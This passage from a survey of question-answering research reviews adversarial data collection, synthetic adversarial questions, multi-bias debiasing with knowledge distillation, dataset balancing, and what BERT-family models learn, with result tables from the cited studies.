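| TriviaQA | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| Average | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |

Models trained on ordinary questions had the highest average score on every dataset. On seven of the twelve, they scored more than 10 points higher than models trained on questions that fooled BERT. In their text, Kaushik and colleagues count nine significant differences, six of them above 10 points.

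BERT's gap may be somewhat inflated, because its training on the fooling questions was unstable. On BioASQ, the standard deviation over the ten runs was 6.0 points, against 2.1 for ordinary questions. RoBERTa was more stable and still scored lower with the fooling questions, averaging 38.0 against 43.9 with the ordinary ones. With the ELECTRA sets, RoBERTa's gap was smaller, 43.4 against 45.6. BERT's results on those sets are hard to interpret, since it scored only 31.5 on SQuAD after training on 14,600 ordinary questions but 56.4 after training on 11,300.

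The clearest exception is DROP, where RoBERTa scored 34.1 after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4 after training on ordinary questions. Natural Questions is a partial exception, because RoBERTa did equally well on it after training on ordinary questions and after training on random adversarial ones. Kaushik and colleagues suggest this is because the passages for both sets of questions came from Natural Questions.

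### Adding the questions to existing data

Researchers would usually add new questions to a dataset they already have. When Kaushik and colleagues added each set of questions to the original 23,100 examples, the average gap between BERT's scores after training with the ordinary questions and with the fooling ones shrank from 9.8 points to 6.1. On DROP the gap reversed slightly, with BERT scoring 19.9 after training with the fooling questions and 19.4 with the ordinary ones.

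BERT averaged 20.2 EM on the twelve datasets when trained on the original examples alone, 29.3 with questions written to fool a model added, and 35.4 with the same number of ordinary questions added instead. A researcher who compared only the first two scores would conclude that the fooling questions improve generalisation, but would miss that ordinary questions improve it more. On SearchQA, the fooling questions lowered the score from 11.3 to 8.7, while ordinary questions raised it to 13.6.

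### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

BERT scored higher on all twelve datasets when trained on random questions from the adversarial group than when trained only on those that had fooled a model. It averaged 30.2 EM with the random questions, so about 6.7 of the 9.8 points lost came from keeping only the questions that worked. The other 3.0 points came from having workers try to fool a model. For RoBERTa, keeping only the questions that worked accounts for 4.6 of the 5.9 points lost.

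This selection made little difference on adversarial tests. On the three parts of AdversarialQA, RoBERTa scored 21.3, 31.3 and 48.0 when trained on the random questions, about the same as when trained on the successful ones. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the attempt to fool a model may matter more than success. That fits the gains on adversarial tests, but most of the loss on unseen datasets came from selecting the successful questions. A researcher who has collected adversarial questions should therefore probably keep the ones the model answered correctly.

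### Why the mix of questions changes

Workers were assigned to the groups at random, so differences between the groups' questions must come from how the questions were collected. Each of the three BERT sets has 1,130 development questions. The number beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Across the same sets, "who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so workers had a reason to ask about something else.

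The shift has two stages. Workers first change what they write, and the selection of successful questions then changes the mix again. If a type of question t makes up a share aₜ of what workers write, and the model gets a share eₜ of that type wrong, its share among the successful questions is

share of t = aₜeₜ / Σₛ aₛeₛ

where the sum runs over all types. Suppose that 40% of the questions ask for a name or date and the model gets 10% of these wrong, while it gets 30% of all the others wrong. Names and dates then make up 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.18) ≈ 18% of the successful questions. With a stronger model whose error rates are 2% and 20%, they make up only about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a better model can push the successful questions further from ordinary ones even if the workers write exactly the same questions.

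A model trained on the successful questions gets little practice with answers that are names or dates, which may be as common as usual in an unseen dataset. Kaushik and colleagues also sampled 100 questions per set and found that numerical reasoning was more common among the questions aimed at BERT, with 18 in the random set and 11 in the successful one, compared with 7 in the ordinary set. Practice with numerical reasoning would help on DROP. However, the questions aimed at ELECTRA showed no such increase, and training on them still improved RoBERTa's results on DROP, so numerical reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

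Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their experience as annotators in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They wrote 100 questions for a competition and fooled the model with 45 of them. The model usually found names and dates, even in passages with several similar names. They fooled it more often with questions that required long answers, asked for both "what" and "why", or drew on separate parts of the passage.

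They also learned to exploit the model's tendency to give short answers. When they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, the model answered "South Pacific Ocean" and left out the mysterious island there. Another strategy was to ask a question as a five-year-old would. Romero Diaz and colleagues say many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably unhelpful for real uses, and suggest that annotation platforms also score naturalness.

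Kaushik and colleagues propose having workers edit existing questions instead of writing new ones. This would keep the mix of questions close to the original set's. They did not test this, and selecting only the successful edits could still change the mix.

### Fewer shortcuts and lower scores

The losses on unseen datasets are compatible with the finding by Mikula and colleagues that training on AdversarialQA is among the most effective ways to reduce reliance on known shortcuts. Adversarial questions rarely repeat the passage's wording, so a model trained on them is less likely to learn word matching as a shortcut. But it also sees few questions with plainly stated answers, which make up a large part of Natural Questions and SQuAD. The gap between the model's scores on questions that word matching helps with and its scores on all others can therefore shrink while both scores fall.

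The two studies also used different data. Mikula and colleagues trained models on AdversarialQA, whose passages come from SQuAD, and measured how much the models relied on individual shortcuts when answering SQuAD questions. Kaushik and colleagues collected new questions on other passages and did not measure reliance on individual shortcuts. Nobody has shown both effects in the same model with matched training sets, so this explanation is still an inference.

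### More rounds of collection

In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, workers wrote questions to fool a model that never changed. If researchers retrain the model on the questions that fooled it, the old tricks stop working and workers have to find new ones. Over many rounds, the questions could cover most of what the task requires instead of one model's weak points.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this over 20 rounds of natural language inference. Workers wrote statements that did or did not follow from one of ten Project Gutenberg passages. One group wrote without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa-Large, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa-Large retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. For a passage about the physicist Michael Faraday, a worker without a model wrote that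 Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the retrained model wrote, "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts."

The test set was about 1,000 statements that experts wrote about the same passages without a model. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated loop reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. By then, data from the fixed model also gave better accuracy than ordinary data, so the advantage didn't depend entirely on updating the model.

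The adversarial statements were also more varied and less biased. A model given the statement without the passage predicted the label correctly for 75.4% of the ordinary data, compared with 69.7% of the data from the updated loop. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues argue that a few are still better value than many ordinary ones.

This answers part of Kaushik and colleagues' objection. A training set of 11,000 questions from one round may be too small and too difficult to learn from, and more rounds may reverse the result. But the expert test used the same ten passages as the training data. On two unseen datasets, HANS and a part of the inference dataset MNLI with different kinds of text, the three final models were about as accurate as their shared starting model. Twenty rounds of adversarial collection therefore improved accuracy on the familiar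 passages but not on unfamiliar ones. There is also no comparable experiment on question answering, which Wallace and colleagues name as a next step.

### Adversarial questions written by models

Researchers can also use a model to generate additional adversarial questions. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a sequel to *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues trained the language model BART on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD examples to generate questions. For a passage about *Doctor Who*, BART trained only on SQuAD generated a question about who had portrayed the Master in a particular episode. When its training data also included the adversarial questions, it generated "Who re-introduced the character of the Master?"

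A generated question may not match its intended answer, so they had six question-answering models check each one. They kept the answer if at least five of the six agreed with it, replaced it if at least two agreed on another, and otherwise discarded the question. This left 314,811 questions on SQuAD passages. They trained RoBERTa-Large on these first, then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. The table compares four training sets. Its averages are calculated from the reported F1 scores on NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The last column is the share of people's new questions that fooled the model.

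| Training data | Average F1 on five unseen datasets | Fooled by people |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 54.9 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 59.0 | 17.6% |
| With synthetic questions on SQuAD passages | 60.7 | 8.8% |
| With 1.5 million more on other Wikipedia passages | 61.4 | 12.3% |

Adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD raised scores on all five datasets, by 10.2 points on Natural Questions and 0.5 on NewsQA. But it also added 30,000 questions to SQuAD's 87,599, which may explain some of the gain, since none of the four models was trained on SQuAD plus 30,000 more ordinary questions. In Kaushik and colleagues' matched comparison, ordinary questions raised scores more.

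The synthetic questions improved scores on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets tested. Here too, the comparison lacks a model trained on as many synthetic questions in SQuAD's ordinary style, so the gains could come from the quantity of data, the adversarial style or both. On TriviaQA, F1 was 70.8 without synthetic questions and 70.2 with questions about SQuAD passages, but it fell to 65.5 when questions about additional Wikipedia passages were included.

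The last two rows show again that a model can do better on unseen datasets and still be easier to fool. The extra 1.5 million questions raised the average score slightly, but people fooled the resulting model more often. The researchers had assigned people to the models at random, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain this.

More recent work has fully automated the adversary. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) gives the same specialist text to a weaker and a stronger language model, then repeatedly revises a question to make their answers differ as much as possible, in order to find what the weaker model misunderstands. But the procedure favours whatever kind of question produces the most disagreement, much as the bonus did for Kaushik and colleagues' workers, and sometimes the stronger model may be the one that is wrong.

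*Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a safeguard against this drift. It trains a model to rewrite requests so that other models, which carry out requests by calling software functions, handle them incorrectly. The model rewrites existing requests instead of inventing new ones, partly so that it won't concentrate on a single type of failure. This is similar to the editing that Kaushik and colleagues had proposed for human workers, but its use in function calling doesn't show whether it would prevent the losses on unseen question-answering datasets.

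## Modelling several biases at once

Adversarial data collection can counter biases that nobody has named, but it also changes the mix of questions. Another approach is to keep an ordinary dataset and train against several named biases together. In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, Wu and colleagues tried this with four biases and tested the resulting models on six unseen datasets. Their BERT model trained on Natural Questions gained an average of 2.36 points of exact match (EM), compared with 0.29 when trained against word overlap alone. However, their method also trains the model to match another model's probabilities, which can raise scores on the same six datasets without any bias model.

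### How the method weights an example

Wu and colleagues first train a teacher, an ordinary BERT model, on each training dataset. Then, in a step called knowledge distillation, a second BERT model, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the start and end of each answer. If a teacher gives one word a probability of 0.7 and its neighbour 0.2, the student learns that the neighbour was a reasonable choice, which it could not learn from an annotation that marks only one word as correct.

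The method uses the four bias models described earlier. One receives only the question word, one receives no question, one receives only the sentence most similar to the question, and one is a very simple network that receives the whole text. Let βₖ(x) be the probability that bias model k gives to the correct start of the answer in example x, or zero if the model gives another word a higher probability. The end of the answer has its own value.

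At least one bias model solves more than half of the examples in four of the five training datasets, so reducing the influence of all these examples would waste much of the data. Wu and colleagues therefore scale each bias by how common it is:

sₖ = 1 − (EM of bias model k) / (EM of the teacher)

The more common a bias is, the smaller its sₖ. In Natural Questions, the similar-sentence model solves 51.0% of examples. An ordinary BERT model has an EM of 63.7 on the development questions. If the teacher's EM is about the same, sₖ is 1 − 51.0/63.7 ≈ 0.20 for the similar-sentence model and about 0.40 for the no-question model, which solves 38.5% of examples.

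The bias weight of an example is the smallest of the four products:

w(x) = minₖ sₖβₖ(x)

Suppose the four bias models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7 to the correct start of a Natural Questions answer. The products are about 0.23, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.27, so w is the smallest, 0.19. If one of the four models had assigned its highest probability to a different word, w would be 0 and the example would keep its full influence.

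Wu and colleagues use this weight in two alternative losses. Multi-bias confidence regularisation flattens the teacher's probabilities with Utama and colleagues' formula, using w in place of a single bias model's probability. If only two words are plausible and the teacher gives the correct one 0.9, the student's target is about 0.85 when w = 0.2 and about 0.55 when w = 0.9. The multi-bias weighted loss leaves the teacher's probabilities alone and reduces the influence of the whole example:

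loss = (1 − w) × Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ / pᵢ)

Here tᵢ and pᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and the sum is zero when the two agree.

Taking the minimum makes the method very mild. An example loses influence only if all four bias models solve it, which happens for 23.2% of Natural Questions and 3.4% of SQuAD. The weight also cannot exceed the smallest sₖ, about 0.20 for Natural Questions, so a change from 0.9 to 0.85 is close to the strongest possible on that dataset. Even if every affected Natural Questions example had the maximum weight, the weighted loss would remove only about 0.232 × 0.20 ≈ 5% of the training signal. Adding a fifth bias model could weaken the method further, since it could lower the weights but never raise them.

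### Results on six unseen datasets

The six test datasets are those in Split II of the MRQA collection. The table gives the change in EM compared with ordinary training, for models trained on one dataset and for a model trained on all five.

| Trained on | Confidence regularisation, in-domain | Confidence regularisation, unseen | Weighted loss, in-domain | Weighted loss, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
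| Natural Questions | +1.29 | +2.36 | +1.24 | +1.72 |
| TriviaQA | +0.85 | +0.82 | +1.63 | +0.75 |
| SQuAD | +0.15 | +0.76 | +0.58 | +0.69 |
| HotpotQA | +0.99 | +0.40 | +1.00 | +0.57 |
| NewsQA | +0.14 | −0.10 | −0.26 | +0.49 |
| All five | +1.31 | +1.14 | +1.18 | +1.28 |

On Natural Questions, confidence regularisation raised the average score on unseen datasets from 33.99 to 36.35. Wu and colleagues applied debiased focal loss with the average of the four bias models' weights, which raised scores by only 0.66 points in-domain and 0.36 on unseen datasets.

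They conclude that debiasing helps more when the training data is more biased. Natural Questions has the largest share of examples that all four bias models solve and shows the largest gain. NewsQA has the smallest share, 1.0%, and shows no clear gain. The three datasets in between fit this pattern less well, since SQuAD gains about as much as TriviaQA even though its share is roughly half as large.

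The gain on HotpotQA is harder to explain. The similar-sentence model solved 56.5% of the HotpotQA training examples, while an ordinary BERT model scored 55.5 on the development questions. These figures come from different examples, but they suggest a scaling factor close to zero, which would mean the bias weights had almost no effect on training. The model trained with them still gained about a point in-domain and about half a point on unseen datasets, so at least this gain probably came from something other than the weights.

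More varied training data helped much more than debiasing. Ordinary training on all five datasets averaged 44.08 on unseen datasets, about ten points above ordinary training on Natural Questions alone. Adding debiasing to the five-dataset training raised that average by another 1.14 points.

### Why RelationExtraction gains little

The gain on RelationExtraction was only 0.27 when the model was trained on Natural Questions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts from Natural Questions that still work on RelationExtraction. Bias models trained on Natural Questions did far better on RelationExtraction than on the other test datasets. One given only the question word scored 30.2 on RelationExtraction and at most 12.7 on the others, while another given no question scored 21.1 and at most 10.4.

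The similar-sentence model's high score on RelationExtraction is weaker evidence of bias, because the dataset's passages average only 30 tokens and the most similar sentence is often the whole passage.

The explanation also fits some training datasets better than others. The table shows how multi-bias confidence regularisation changed EM on each test dataset.

| Test dataset | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | HotpotQA | All five |
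|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | +2.19 | 0.00 | +1.60 | −0.26 | −1.20 |
| RACE | +2.53 | +0.30 | +1.48 | +0.44 | −1.04 |
| BioASQ | +1.53 | +1.79 | −2.79 | −0.40 | +3.26 |
| TextbookQA | +3.72 | +0.14 | +2.39 | +1.13 | +5.52 |
| RelationExtraction | +0.27 | +0.44 | −0.78 | −1.39 | −0.97 |
| DuoRC | +3.93 | +2.26 | +2.67 | +2.87 | +1.27 |

RelationExtraction benefited least when the model was trained on Natural Questions or HotpotQA. When it was trained on SQuAD, BioASQ lost more than RelationExtraction. When it was trained on all five datasets, DROP and RACE lost more, although the bias models scored poorly on both. Some of these changes are very small. RACE has only 674 questions in this collection, so its gain of 0.30 after training on TriviaQA amounts to two questions.

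Scores on DuoRC and TextbookQA, the two test datasets with the longest passages, improved in every case except one: TextbookQA scores barely changed when the model was trained on TriviaQA. Passage length could therefore matter as much as bias. Wu and colleagues did not separate the two effects or measure how much their models relied on the four biases before and after training.

### One bias compared with four

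The poor result for lexical overlap might suggest that a method has to treat several biases to help on unseen datasets. Wu and colleagues also tried treating each of the other biases alone. The table gives the changes compared with ordinary training on Natural Questions, calculated from the differences they report.

| Bias treated | Confidence regularisation, in-domain | Confidence regularisation, unseen | Weighted loss, in-domain | Weighted loss, unseen |
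|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question word | −2.59 | +1.56 | +0.49 | +0.71 |
| No question | −0.95 | +1.97 | +1.11 | +0.77 |
| Lexical overlap | −5.34 | +0.29 | +0.58 | +1.03 |
| Shallow patterns | −2.82 | +1.50 | +1.70 | +1.04 |
| All four | +1.29 | +2.36 | +1.24 | +1.72 |

Every version improved on unseen datasets. Lexical overlap was the worst bias to treat with confidence regularisation, and treating the no-question bias alone gave 1.97 of the 2.36 points gained. Treating all four biases together still gave the best results on unseen datasets with both losses.

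For confidence regularisation, this comparison changes the strength of the debiasing as well as the number of biases. The single-bias versions use the bias model's full probability as the weight, without the scaling factor. About half of the Natural Questions examples can receive weights of up to 1 when overlap is the only bias, whereas a quarter can receive weights of up to about 0.2 when all four biases are combined. The combined method may do better in-domain mainly because it changes the training so little.

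The scaling factor has a mixed effect. Removing it reduced the four-bias version of confidence regularisation's gain on unseen datasets from 2.36 to 1.02. For the weighted loss, removing it increased the gain from 1.72 to 2.10, although F1 fell slightly.

### How much comes from the teacher

All versions in the last table share a teacher. When Wu and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with the annotated answers but kept the bias weights, the weighted loss's change in EM on unseen datasets fell from +1.72 to −0.23, and its gain in F1 fell from 1.96 to 0.62. The in-domain gain fell by about half, to 0.64 EM. They could not run this test for confidence regularisation, because it works by changing the teacher's probabilities.

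The opposite test would keep the teacher and set every bias weight to zero. Wu and colleagues do not report this test for question answering, so we cannot tell from their results how much the bias weights add to distillation. Mikula and colleagues' later experiments with confidence regularisation also lacked this comparison. Wu and colleagues also do not report repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much an average varies by chance.

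Utama and colleagues tested a distillation-only model in natural language inference. It scored 64.4% on HANS, compared with 61.1% for ordinary training and 69.1% for their full method, so distillation accounted for 3.3 points of the full method's 8.0-point gain. HANS tests the same bias that the weights targeted, so the weights might contribute a smaller share of the gain on an ordinary unseen dataset.

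The closest comparison in question answering is *Not to Overfit or Underfit the Source Domains?* (Sultan, Sil and Florian, 2022), which trained BERT-Base on five of the six Split I datasets at a time and tested it on the same six unseen datasets as Wu and colleagues. Distillation without a bias model raised average F1 from 53.1 to 56.2, and adding 500,000 machine-written questions per training dataset raised it to 57.6. Wu and colleagues' confidence regularisation raised F1 from 54.4 to 55.5 when they trained on five datasets.

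The two gains are not directly comparable because Sultan and colleagues' teacher, BERT-Large, has three times as many parameters as the student, while Wu and colleagues used a teacher the same size as the student. But the results show that imitating a teacher, without identifying any biases, can produce a larger gain than Wu and colleagues obtained.

Distillation alone also raised F1 least on RelationExtraction, by 0.8, compared with 1.5 on BioASQ and between 3.3 and 4.5 on the other four datasets. RelationExtraction had less room for improvement because its F1 was already 83.3 before distillation, more than 28 points above any of the others. A small gain on it is therefore not a sign that a model has given up a useful shortcut.

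Sultan and colleagues think that small models do poorly on unseen datasets mainly because they have learned too little from their training data, rather than too many of its quirks. Distillation raised F1 by 1.4 points in-domain and 3.1 on unseen datasets. Three methods that discourage a model from learning features specific to one dataset raised average F1 by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, and combining any of them with distillation gave a lower score than distillation alone. Neither group compared its gains with the trend among ordinary models, so the effective robustness of their models is unknown.

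### Later tests of the method

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) reran multi-bias confidence regularisation and compared it with changes to the training data. They trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on the same six unseen datasets. The table gives exact-match (EM) scores.

| Training | Natural Questions | Average on six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
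| Ordinary | 63.76 | 32.91 |
| Multi-bias confidence regularisation | 64.58 | 34.34 |
| Five more datasets added | 65.07 | 42.69 |
| Altered copies of the questions added | 63.84 | 32.35 |
| Only the 10% hardest to answer without the question | 49.56 | 21.38 |

Debiasing improved scores on all six unseen datasets, but the average gain was 1.43 points, compared with the 2.36 that Wu and colleagues reported. The ordinary models in the two studies also differed by about a point, and the debiased model here scored only 0.35 points above Wu and colleagues' ordinary model. The score on RelationExtraction rose by 0.82 points, more than on DROP, RACE or BioASQ, which again doesn't fit the explanation based on shared biases.

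Adding five datasets improved performance by 9.78 points, nearly seven times the gain from debiasing. Adding them also made the training data about five times larger, so the improvement comes from both the quantity and the variety of the data.

The last row of the table gives the result of deleting biased examples instead of giving them less weight. Gokhale and colleagues trained models to answer from the passage without the question, then kept only the tenth of the examples on which these models did worst. The average on unseen datasets fell by 11.53 points. Part of this loss must come from having 90% less data, but they did not train on a random tenth of Natural Questions for comparison. In their experiments on recognising digits in images, filtered data gave worse results on unseen datasets than the same amount of randomly chosen data. In natural language inference, however, filtering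 raised average accuracy on the unseen tests from 61.7% to 65.8%, but lowered in-domain accuracy from 89.6% to 62.6%.

*Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, from January 2026, applies the bias weights that Wu and colleagues had calculated to ELECTRA-small. With teachers for five datasets, EM rose from 78.1 to 79.9 on SQuAD, from 52.8 to 55.0 on AddSent, and from 62.5 to 64.4 on AddOneSent. AddSent and AddOneSent derive from SQuAD, which was one of the training datasets, so the study doesn't test whether the method helps on an unseen dataset.

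It also provides little evidence that the model became harder to mislead. The gap between SQuAD and AddSent narrowed only from 25.3 to 24.9 points. The new model corrected seven of 100 sampled errors that the original model had made on the two misleading sets. Of the 61 errors that the study attributes to word matching, it corrected four. The sample contained only the original model's errors, so it could not show whether the new model failed on questions that the original had answered correctly. Here too, no model was trained with distillation alone.

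### Whether a list of biases can be complete

Wu and colleagues' bias models mostly represent patterns that researchers had already noticed, and even a much longer list of known biases would probably leave some out. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious. For example, "amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, because the sentence may be negated or sarcastic. In a dataset with two equally common labels and no such correlations, every word would appear equally often with both labels.

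They use a simple model to show why real datasets are not like this. Suppose that writers choose examples from a perfectly balanced source, but reject an example with probability r when it contains a certain word and has a negative label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with a positive label is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r = 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. This difference is about half a standard error in 100 examples, which looks like chance, but more than five standard errors in 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore leaves the bias just as strong and makes more of these small correlations detectable.

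Gardner and colleagues tested the roughly 28,000 distinct words in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and found that a very large number had a detectable correlation with a label, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". When given a single word as input, models trained on SNLI assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most strongly correlated words than for the least correlated ones.

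Removing all single-word correlations would still leave correlations between combinations of words and labels. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

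Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but then a model could no longer learn from the four phrases what "not" does. If a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, a model can learn nothing from it. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing removes all the spurious patterns and keeps the useful ones.

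They also doubt that researchers should want to remove every correlation, though they accept that removing some can improve generalisation. Text leaves much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with likely assumptions, such as that a person who receives a gift is happy. A model without these correlations would have no sensible default when the text doesn't settle the matter. They suggest training on more examples of negation, sarcasm and similar contexts, and letting models decline to answer when they are unsure.

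The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" helps sort real reviews, but they want to test whether a model understands how words combine.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) offers a way to decide which correlations are likely to fail on other data. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The correlation with "pizza" is likely to fail elsewhere because the word has no effect on the label, whereas the correlation with "amazing" would fail only if the word's meaning or typical use changed. Counting words cannot distinguish the two cases, so Eisenstein argues that someone has to supply knowledge of the task.

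The same test distinguishes some question-answering biases from others. Moving the sentence that contains the answer elsewhere in the passage usually leaves the answer unchanged, so position, like "pizza", is not real evidence. Changing "when" to "where" usually does change the answer, so the question word is real evidence, and a model goes wrong only by relying on it too much. Wu and colleagues' method still treats the question word as a bias, although the method's small weights limit the damage.

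An incomplete list may be enough if it includes the strongest shortcuts. In Alavi's linear model, where each shortcut adds to or subtracts from the real evidence, a classifier is right on every combination of helpful and misleading shortcuts when

strength of the real evidence > total strength of the remaining shortcuts

For instance, suppose that the evidence has strength 1, that four shortcuts have strengths 2.5, 2, 0.4 and 0.3, and that training can remove each shortcut completely without affecting the others. If training removes the two strongest, the remaining two have a combined strength of 0.7 and can never outweigh the evidence. If it removes every shortcut except the one with strength 2.5, the model will still fail whenever that shortcut is misleading.

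Debiasing may fail even with a correct list of biases. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested a debiasing method on UrbanCars, an image dataset in which the background and a nearby object both act as shortcuts for the type of car. When experts named both shortcuts, accuracy on the hardest group of images reached at most 30.65%, compared with 38.71% for an ordinary linear classifier without debiasing. The paper suggests that the two shortcuts overlap in the model's internal vectors, so removing one leaves part of the other. Biases in question answering may overlap similarly, since the same words of a question can affect both word matching and distance.

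Similar problems affect reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a case in which strongly correcting for a preference about answer length reversed the preference and made the scores less accurate. The paper also describes a method that reduced several shortcut correlations almost to zero at once, but the test did not check whether the language model would learn to exploit something else with further training.

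Some methods look for biased examples without a list of known biases. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) compares one such method with one that targets word-overlap bias in natural language inference. The method without a list of biases gained 1.1 points on average across other inference datasets, while the targeted method lost 0.5 and 0.6 points on two of them.

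## What models learn from question-answering data

Training a model to avoid a shortcut doesn't teach it to read, and an F1 score doesn't show what the model has learned instead. To find out, researchers have tried to define what reading requires, corrupted the data to see which questions a model can still answer, and tested models on text written after their training ended.

### What would count as reading

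Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, give the example of a passage saying that Leo Strauss wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli* and that "he" was born in Germany. The question is where the book's author was born. A careful reader works out that Strauss is the author and that "he" refers to him. A model can skip both steps and pick the place name nearest to "born".

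They therefore propose that a system has human-level competence at a task only if it meets three conditions:

- It performs the task correctly.
- It relies mostly on information that a competent person would also find relevant.
- It keeps doing so when the data change in ways that wouldn't trouble a competent person.

An in-domain score measures only whether the answers are correct. Even a perfect score guarantees little about other data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* proves that a model can solve every new problem of the kind it trained on and still fail when given one part of such a problem on its own.

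To test whether models use the relevant information, Ray Choudhury and colleagues changed questions or passages so that the correct answer changed too. One question was about which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* (2003) or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932). Replacing "earlier" with "later" reverses the answer, so a model that ignores this word can't get both versions right. They also estimated how much each word influenced the model's answer, and looked for cases where these estimates agreed with the results of the first test.

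Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested five fine-tuned models of the BERT family. The larger models were more likely to use the right information when comparing things, but not when linking a pronoun to a name. Even the larger models had trouble generalising, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had learned particular word patterns instead of how comparison works.

A dataset's questions can also miss most of what a reader learns from a text. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that dataset makers should first decide what a reader ought to know after reading. For a story, they list where things are, the order of events, what caused them, and why the characters acted as they did. In their example, a dog called Rover runs out of the door, feels the rain and runs back inside. Any human reader knows that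 Rover came in to stay dry. Question writers rarely ask about such things because the answers seem obvious, and an extractive dataset can't include these questions unless the passage states the answer.

Dunietz and colleagues also object to making questions harder for its own sake. HotpotQA questions require information from two paragraphs and DROP questions require arithmetic, but a hard question may still test something that no application needs. They recommend using invented stories, since a model can't have seen the contents elsewhere. In a small trial, models from 2020 did badly on questions of this kind.

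### BERT on five datasets

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned BERT-Base separately on five existing datasets: SQuAD2, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, NewsQA and QuAC, in which one crowdworker questions another about a Wikipedia article. All five included unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is to decline to answer. The table gives F1 scores.

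| Trained on | SQuAD2 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

Each model outperformed the others on the dataset it was trained on. QuAC was hard even for the model trained on it, partly because its questions depend on the earlier conversation, which Sen and Saffari left out.

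Three of the four models trained on other datasets scored about 50 on SQuAD2, but these scores don't show how much reading skill transferred. About half of SQuAD2's test questions are unanswerable, so a model that never gave an answer would also score about 50. Talmor and Berant's results on the original SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions, are better evidence that some skill transferred.

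Sen and Saffari also counted how many of the five models got each question right. More models answered an answerable question correctly when it shared more of its words with the passage, but on unanswerable questions, greater overlap meant that fewer models correctly declined to answer. Overlap seems to prompt a model to answer whether or not the passage contains an answer.

### Wrong labels

In their next experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced the correct answer in 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training examples with a random string of the same length from the same passage. They then tested the models on unaltered questions. The table gives F1 scores on the answerable questions.

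| Training answers | SQuAD2 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 78.5 | 46.8 | 70.6 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
| 10% random | 77.1 | 36.6 | 68.1 | 16.4 | 50.8 |
| 50% random | 73.9 | 10.9 | 60.5 | 1.8 | 30.2 |
| 90% random | 32.1 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

BERT still scored 32.1 on SQuAD2, or 41% of its normal score, when 90% of the answers in its training data were randomised. Sen and Saffari conclude that some questions must be trivial to answer, because the model could hardly have learned anything from random strings.

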